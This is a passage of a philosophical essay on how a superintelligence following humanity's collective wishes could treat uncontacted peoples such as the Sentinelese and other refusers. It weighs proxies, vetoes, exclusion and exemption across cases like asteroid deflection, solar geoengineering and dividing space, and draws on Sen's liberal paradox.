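India restrains outsiders rather than the Sentinelese. According to Arab News, the police mount surprise patrols around the island, and the American who landed there with a can of Diet Coke spent 25 days in jail and paid a fine of about $161. After the Sentinelese killed Chau in 2018, the police arrested people who had helped him reach the island and did not try to arrest any islanders. This approach lets the Sentinelese keep their own way of dealing with strangers, however dangerous it is, because strangers can avoid the danger by staying away.

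India forbids the islanders nothing, so it does not owe them the kind of compensation Nozick describes, but it may well owe them something when it fails to keep poachers out of their waters.

A superintelligence could also run such a zone, as long as it stayed outside too. But this approach works only for people who have a territory. Kahnawà:ke has one, though people cross it constantly. An anarchist living in a block of flats cannot have a five-kilometre exclusion zone, so her exemption would have to be something closer to Nozick's arrangement.

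People who discuss AI online sometimes say North Sentinel shows what alignment looks like. India is far more powerful than the Sentinelese, gets nothing from them and could find other uses for the island, but it leaves them alone because it respects how they want to live. Perhaps the best humanity can expect from a superintelligence is the same treatment.

The comparison does show that a much stronger party can leave a weaker one alone for decades, even when the weaker one can't force it to. But the Sentinelese did not design India or give it instructions, as people do with AI. They benefit from values that Indian officials happen to hold, and officials have held other values. The government that guards North Sentinel has also approved a port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, where the Shompen live. An AI that left all of humanity alone, as India leaves the Sentinelese alone, would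 also disappoint most people, because they would like it to cure their diseases.

### The protector can change its mind

What happened to the Shompen could happen on North Sentinel. Whoever has the power to exempt the islanders by keeping every boat away can also end the exemption by letting boats through. The islanders would have no say in this and would probably learn of it when somebody landed.

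A superintelligence would make this worse in one respect, because it could close off an island or control it perfectly. India's police chief in the Andamans admits that his officers cannot prevent every incident, and a state that cannot fully close off an island would also have some trouble controlling it.

One answer is to build the exemption into the AI so that no later majority can remove it. Yudkowsky expects that humanity might eventually choose a similar protection, a Bill of Rights that binds every later version of the AI even if people change their minds. He refuses to write one himself at the start. He says that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and the mistakes might be permanent.

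That is a good reason not to fix most rights in advance, but it applies less to an exemption. If a permanent right to own land turned out to be a mistake, everyone harmed by it would be stuck with it. An exempt people can end its own exemption by making contact, so it can correct an error that hurts it, provided it knows enough to see the error. Outsiders can never use the territory, but that is a small loss when the territory is an island ten kilometres wide. Somebody would still have to adjust the boundaries for peoples who move around, as the Tagaeri do, and would therefore keep some power over them.

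### Deaths that the AI could prevent

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that if you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you must pull her out, even though it will ruin your clothes. By this reasoning, an AI that could cure a child on North Sentinel but stayed outside the boundary would seem to be acting wrongly.

India has a good defence against this complaint, because a doctor who landed on the island might kill more people than she cured. A superintelligence that could make contact medically safe would lose that defence, and many lives could be at stake. The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan reported in 2007 that an average of about 57% of children in the hunter-gatherer societies they studied lived to the age of 15. Nobody knows the figure for the Sentinelese, but if it is similar, about 43 of every 100 children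 born on the island die before 15, most of them probably from causes that a superintelligence could treat.

Defenders of exemption can reply that rescuers must not drag an adult out of the water if he is waving them away. This is true, but the Sentinelese have refused visitors, not antibiotics, which they have never heard of.

Without crossing the boundary, the AI could treat anyone who came out and keep out trespassers who might start an epidemic. Outsiders have an especially strong duty to prevent such an epidemic, because they would have caused it. But these measures would not help a baby with pneumonia on the island.

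A person who favours exemption has to accept that some of these babies will die when the AI could have saved them, and believe that it would be worse for the AI to take charge of a people who have tried to keep every outsider away. It is possible to believe this, but it is harder because the babies did not make the decision to refuse help.

### Children who never chose

Adults who keep outsiders away also decide for their children, who may grow up without knowing there was a choice. Courts have faced a milder version of this problem.

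*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned Amish parents who refused to send their children to school after eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A local court fined them five dollars each. The Supreme Court sided with the parents on grounds of religious freedom. It thought one or two years of high school would add little to the training the children received at home and would endanger a way of life that had lasted for centuries.

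Justice William Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the children's futures were at stake. Only one of the three, Frieda Yoder, had told the court that she shared her parents' views, and he wanted the courts to ask the other two. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, so the children's wishes were not the issue.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends giving such groups wide autonomy. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argues that a community may live by rules that outsiders find illiberal as long as its members are free to leave. Members have that freedom in practice only if a wider society is willing to take them in. He does not think outsiders should require the group to educate its children for life elsewhere.

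Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people who most need this freedom to leave often don't really have it. A girl who has had little schooling and married young may have no money, no skills that outsiders will pay for, and no experience of making decisions alone. Even if she could leave, she might lose everyone she loves. Okin asks why a girl should have to choose between her family and decent treatment.

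This dispute matters less than it might seem for most refusers. A teenager in Kahnawà:ke can cross the river to Montreal, and a young Mohawk could vote on an AI if the organisers accepted her ballot. The AI should not treat a nation's refusal as the refusal of every person in it, and it could tell each person at 18 that it does not. Amish children are in a harder position, but they see cars and shops and can talk to people who use them.

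A girl on North Sentinel would pass Kukathas's test if some society outside were willing to receive her and nobody held her back. She would fail Okin's completely, because she speaks a language that nobody outside knows, has no immunity to outsiders' diseases, and cannot want a life she has never heard of. A superintelligence could translate for her and protect her from disease once she left. But to make it possible for her to want to leave, it would have to tell her about the outside world, which would end the isolation of everybody around her.

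The objection weakens the argument from refusal, because the adults' arrows are evidence only of what the adults want. An AI that leaves the island alone for the children's sake needs another reason, such as the harm of breaking up the only community they have. But the objection does not establish that the AI should tell her. Children never choose how they grow up, and contact would impose just as much on the next generation, who could not grow up as Sentinelese in isolation even if they would have preferred to.

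### Power over themselves

Christian Rovner, the reader who objected to Yudkowsky that CEV could coerce individuals, thought some rights should hold whatever the majority wanted. Yudkowsky replied that such a right exists only in the minds of people who believe in it, and asked where the AI was supposed to find it. If most people didn't believe in the right, he asked, did Rovner want the few who did to have power over him? Rovner answered that he wanted them to have power "not over me, but over themselves."

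This is what Alfred and the Haudenosaunee ask for. Yudkowsky replied that it is a complete design for the world, because an AI that gave each person power over themselves and nobody else would be enforcing libertarianism on everyone, including people who would rather live under collective rules. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to start with a design that allows coercion. But he was unsure that it is, and wanted a starting design that humanity could get out of.

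Giving each person a separate sphere could make mistakes in the original rules permanent. If the programmers forgot to say who controls a river that runs through two spheres, the person upstream could dam it. She could then refuse any correction to the rule, because it would reduce her power over her own sphere. Under a collective design, humanity could correct the rule or decide to adopt separate spheres later. Yudkowsky says that if people could only move from separate spheres to a collective design, and not the reverse, he would start with separate spheres.

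Rovner is probably right that separate spheres for all 8.2 billion people would be a trap. But a collective design only lets humanity grant exemptions later, and the people who want one would have to wait for permission from a majority they never joined. He could also have proposed something more modest, in which an AI starts with collective rules for nearly everyone and a provisional exemption for uncontacted peoples that humanity could revise after thinking the matter through.

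Yudkowsky does not discuss this arrangement, but his caution about irreversible steps supports it. An AI that at first leaves the Sentinelese alone can still approach them ten years later, but it could not restore their isolation after making contact. The argument is weaker for refusers, because they have already lived for generations alongside governments they reject. If an AI wrongly bound Taiaiake Alfred to the collective instructions, it could release him later, though he would have a legitimate complaint about the years in between.

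## Giving different decisions different rules

A provisional exemption for the Sentinelese is attractive because it concerns only their island and the AI could end it later. Few decisions are both so local and reversible. Proxies, vetoes, exclusion and exemption have each looked sensible for some decisions and absurd for others, so perhaps an AI should not apply any one of them to every decision.

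Decisions can be sorted by whether the AI can confine their effects to people who agreed and whether it can undo them later. If it can do both, the choice of rule hardly matters. For example, a town that wants an AI to run its buses can try it for a year without affecting anyone elsewhere. If it can do neither, a mistake permanently affects people who never agreed to the decision.

A decision can fail the first test even if its effects stay in one place. If the AI put medicine in a stream on North Sentinel, the medicine would stay on the island but reach islanders who didn't want it. The second test applies to waiting as well as acting, because doing nothing also has consequences and some opportunities can be lost permanently.

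### An asteroid and a cure

Suppose an asteroid about a kilometre wide is due to hit the Earth in ten years. It would flatten a region and ruin harvests everywhere. An AI could push it aside but could not limit who the deflection would affect, and the consequences of waiting would be as permanent as those of acting.

A veto fails in the asteroid case, because the AI would have to let the asteroid hit if about 50 islanders had not answered. Exemption is impossible, since the AI cannot save the world's harvests from the asteroid without also protecting the island. Proxy counting works unusually well, because a stranger can safely say that the islanders would rather not starve.

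Exclusion gives the same answer without consulting anyone, and its flaw appears only if the attempt to push the asteroid off course might fail. A slow push moves the expected point of impact along a line across the Earth's surface until the asteroid misses. If the push stops halfway, the asteroid still hits, but in a different place. A proxy for the Sentinelese would have reason to care whether the line crossed the Bay of Bengal, but planners who had excluded them would not.

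Suppose a deadly fever breaks out on North Sentinel, and the AI has a cure and a safe way to deliver it. It can confine the effects to the island by keeping boats away, but it cannot undo the contact if it delivers the cure, or the deaths if it doesn't. Exclusion and proxy counting both fail here, because either would let outsiders decide what happens to the islanders' bodies.

A veto and an exemption would both keep the AI off the island, and people it could have saved would die, including children who never refused anything. But a veto also lets the islanders say yes. If a woman paddled out to a patrol boat with a sick child, she would be asking for help, and the AI should give it. Under an exemption that barred the AI from any dealings with the islanders, it would have to turn her away.

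### Cooling the planet

People were arguing about consent to cooling the planet well before a superintelligence could do it. The most studied method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space, as volcanic eruptions do. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament, says such methods might reduce climate risk globally but increase it in some regions. UNEP's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2026), a working paper from the UN's environment programme, finds that current science does not support them as a viable response to climate change.

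Even if a superintelligence settled the science, the question of who should decide would remain open. *Who decides?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports that there is still no agreement on that question.

Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines three kinds of consent that might make such a project legitimate:

- **Explicit consent** means that people actually agree. Nobody could ask everyone affected, some of whom are not born yet. It is also unclear how a yes can be voluntary when nobody can opt out.
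- **Implied consent** means inferring agreement from what people have already accepted, such as another technology with a similar level of risk. This assumes that people's values carry over from one kind of decision to another, and it lets experts decide for everybody else. In any case, the Sentinelese have not accepted any comparable technology.
- **Hypothetical consent** is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as fair and rational ones. CEV is a close relative. Wong doubts that people with very different ideas of a good life would accept the same conditions. If the fairness of the conditions is what justifies the decision, consent may add nothing.

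Wong thinks much of the debate assumes explicit consent is needed because it assumes participatory democracy, in which people take part in decisions directly. Someone who prefers representative democracy might accept less than explicit consent. One approach he describes would match the kind of consent to the project and the political beliefs of the people affected. That could work for the Haudenosaunee, whose chiefs decide by consensus, but outsiders don't know what political beliefs uncontacted peoples hold.

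Some Indigenous peoples have already objected to solar geoengineering. In June 2021 the Saami Council, which speaks for the Sámi of northern Europe, asked Harvard University to stop all its work on the technology, wherever it took place. Researchers had planned to test equipment for a balloon experiment at a space centre in the Sámi homeland in Sweden. The Council wrote that "this technology is not something we see as a part of our chosen future", and thirty-five Indigenous groups also signed the letter.

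In *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, Risse (2023) argues that Harvard, where he teaches philosophy, should respectfully disagree and find another place for the experiment. He would still give Indigenous views a strong voice, because future generations cannot join the debate and he thinks listening to peoples with a different attitude to nature is the best available substitute.

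Risse's answer would give the Sámi a veto over their own land but not over the sky. A Sámi critic could reply that this distinction matters little, because particles released elsewhere would still change the sky above Sámi land. Better rainfall forecasts might not satisfy such critics either. According to *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, civil society groups often object because of colonial history and the integrity of the Earth.

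Pacaol and Tumulak (*Earned Consent*, 2026) argue that others may override a refusal if the people refusing are the main contributors to the emissions that caused the climate crisis. The Sentinelese have contributed practically nothing to those emissions, so this argument does not justify overriding them. But it does not follow that their silence should stop everyone else from acting while the planet keeps warming.

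Cooling seems to pass the second test because it would be easy to undo in its first year, but it would probably get harder to undo every year after that. Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, says the particles typically stay up for 12 to 18 months, so the AI could stop spraying. But the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* notes that cooling would mask warming without addressing its root causes. If emissions continued for fifty years during the cooling, stopping would bring much of the masked warming back quickly.

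Exemption is impossible because nobody can live outside the atmosphere. Exclusion fails because regional harm could fall on people nobody had considered. That leaves proxy counting, but a proxy cannot know whether the Sentinelese would want strangers to manage their weather. The proxy can at least find out whether a plan would dry up their water or damage their reef, and object if it would.

The spokeswoman for a small island would need more than a place in the negotiations. Two studies funded by ARIA found that politics and state sovereignty tended to drive negotiations over cooling the planet, and that negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. They could overlook her even more easily. She would have a better chance if the AI started with a small amount of cooling and had to stop while someone investigated her objection.

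Some philosophers set conditions that do not depend on consent alone. *Beware the Toll Dodgers* (Gardiner and Obst, 2026) defends the Tollgate Principles, ethical requirements meant as "the price that must be paid" by anyone serious about pursuing solar geoengineering.

### Dividing up space

Suppose humanity tells the AI to permanently divide the resources beyond Earth among people. The decision would affect everyone's descendants, and nobody could undo it.

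Exclusion fails badly because the people left out would get nothing, and neither would any of their grandchildren who later joined the outside world. Exemption would have the same result unless the AI kept something back for them to claim. A proxy could ask for an equal share, but she would be guessing about a question further from their lives than almost any other. The people she represents would also depend on a trustee they had never heard of, much as Brazil's isolated peoples depend on FUNAI.

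A veto would hold up the division for as long as any people stayed uncontacted. Waiting would do fairly little harm here, unlike with the asteroid. The expansion of the universe carries only a tiny fraction of distant galaxies out of reach each year, and the metal in nearby asteroids will still be there in a century. The AI could avoid most of the problem by granting long leases and holding back a reserve. Refusers could leave their part of the reserve untouched, as the Sioux have done with their money.

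| Decision | Proxy counting | Veto | Exclusion | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting an asteroid | Works, because almost everyone wants to live | Fails, because silence lets it hit | Works unless the push fails | Impossible |
| Cooling the planet | Can detect harm but not consent | Fails, because a few people decide for everyone | Fails, because nobody considers regional harm | Impossible |
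| Offering a cure on their land | Fails, because it can override refusal | Works, at a cost in lives | Fails, because outsiders decide | Respects refusal but may turn away people who want help |
| Dividing up space permanently | Protects a share by guesswork | Blocks the division, fairly cheaply | Fails, because the loss is permanent | Fails without a reserve |

### A combined rule

No column works for all four decisions, but together they suggest a rule with four parts:

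1. People have a veto over what the AI does on their own land and to their own bodies.
2. When a decision reaches everyone, proxies speak for those who cannot answer.
3. The AI prefers steps it can undo.
4. Anyone may join or leave the collective instructions at any time.

This is one candidate, put together for this argument rather than taken from a published proposal. The third part has some support from Yudkowsky, whose main advice to humanity for after superintelligence arrives was "Take it sloooow."

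In the second part, proxies would watch for harm but not cast ballots. A refuser would get only an official who objected in her own name, not the refuser's.

Under the fourth part, refusers could opt out of any decision whose effects the AI can confine. Some might opt out just before they had to bear a burden and return for the benefits, so the organisers would probably need a notice period. For uncontacted peoples, the option would have to stay open without anyone telling them about it, as it does under Possuelo's rule.

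### When personal choices conflict with unanimous wishes

The combined rule protects some personal choices and leaves the rest to humanity. The economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very weak version of this arrangement can lead to contradiction. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from choices that society should leave to the individual, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, however "nosey" the majority may be about it. He considers methods for combining everyone's rankings into a choice for society, and asks for three things:

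- The method has to work whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each have a pair of options between which their own preference decides for society.

No method can satisfy all three. Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even happier to see Prude forced to read it, as Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) explains.

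| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude is entitled to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He prefers nobody, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd is entitled to make the same choice for himself, and he would rather read it, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle society must too.

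Society therefore ranks Lewd reading the book above nobody reading it, nobody above Prude, and Prude above Lewd. Whichever option it picks, it ranks another one higher. Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* concludes that the paradox "ties the liberal society in knots".

The same thing can happen between a refuser and a neighbour who takes part in the collective instructions. Suppose the AI has one trial implant, which monitors the wearer's health and gives advice. The refuser wants nobody to wear it. If somebody must, she would rather wear it herself, because she would ignore the advice and her neighbour would obey it. The neighbour would most like her to wear it, because he hopes she would come to accept the AI. His second choice is to wear it himself, and his last is for nobody to wear it.

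Her veto over her own body puts "nobody" above "the refuser", and his control over his own body puts "the participant" above "nobody". But both of them prefer "the refuser" to "the participant", so the rankings form a circle again. An AI therefore could not keep a promise to respect personal vetoes and also do whatever everyone preferred.

Uncontacted peoples are less likely to get caught in such a conflict, because an AI that doesn't know what they want cannot claim that a group including them is unanimous. But if the AI predicted their rankings, it could count those predictions as agreement and use the resulting unanimity to overrule somebody's personal choice.

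### Ways out of the conflict

*Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* considers giving up the Pareto principle as one way out. In Nozick's version, rights first remove some options, and society then chooses among the rest. The refuser goes without the implant and the participant wears it. The drawback is that both would have preferred the reverse.

The AI could also ignore nosy wishes, much as Cederborg proposed. It would disregard her view of his implant and his view of hers, and the unanimous wish would disappear. But somebody would then have to distinguish nosiness from concern. The participant might sincerely say that he is worried about her health, and under Cederborg's exception for well-being, the AI would count that wish again.

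The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people could give up a right when using it would leave them worse off. Prude could agree to read the book so that Lewd doesn't, and the refuser could agree to wear the implant so that the participant doesn't. Both people in each pair would prefer this to the outcome their rights would produce. But uncontacted peoples could not make such bargains, and allowing them gives people a reason to threaten whatever would upset a refuser most until she agrees to join in.

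Sen assumes that everyone sees the options in the same way, but an islander might regard the implant as an illness. Mapping Ignorance describes a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when people understand and describe the same events differently.

A stronger idea of freedom does not help either. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. An exemption that the AI could cancel at will would not meet that standard. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) shows that Pettit's freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and runs into a version of the same paradox.

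Putting personal vetoes first suits the combined rule best. Two people may then miss an outcome they would both have preferred, but that outcome involved putting a device in a woman who didn't want one.

### Who sorts the decisions

Somebody still has to decide which decisions are local and which the AI can undo, and the answer often determines who wins. Harvard's researchers could describe their balloon as a small, brief experiment, while the Saami Council treated it as part of a plan to change the whole planet. Both descriptions are reasonable because, as Wong notes, some critics think research builds momentum towards deployment.

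A dishonest sorter could do much worse. He could claim that the fever on North Sentinel might spread to India, so that the decision about the cure would count as affecting everyone and the islanders would lose their veto. He could call a division of the asteroids reversible because the leases end after 10,000 years. He would hold much of the power that the combined rule was supposed to limit. If the AI did the sorting, people might be unable to check its work.

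The best reply is that the sorter only predicts whether something will reach the islanders, while a guardian decides what is good for them. Others can check the sorter's predictions. If he says a cooling project will not change the island's rainfall, for example, they can compare that with satellite measurements.

The organisers could also let the sorter add protection but not remove it, much as Yudkowsky allowed his programmers to stop the AI but not to direct it ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"). The sorter could rule that a supposedly global project needs a people's consent because it would use their land, but he could not take away a veto they already had. He should also have no stake in the result, which would rule out both the company that wants to drill and the AI proposing to act.

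Under this limit, a sorter who insisted on everyone's consent could block the deflection and let the asteroid hit. The rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies. Governments have often declared emergencies when it suited them, so the exception could allow only the smallest step that keeps later choices open. That would permit pushing the asteroid aside but not dividing up the asteroid belt. Cooling the planet might qualify for a year or two, but somebody would have to decide when the emergency was over.

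So the reply reduces the sorter's power without removing it. The simpler rules also give someone a similar power, because someone has to appoint the proxies, decide whose silence counts as a veto, or draw the boundary of an exemption. Drawing that boundary took Ecuador eight years.
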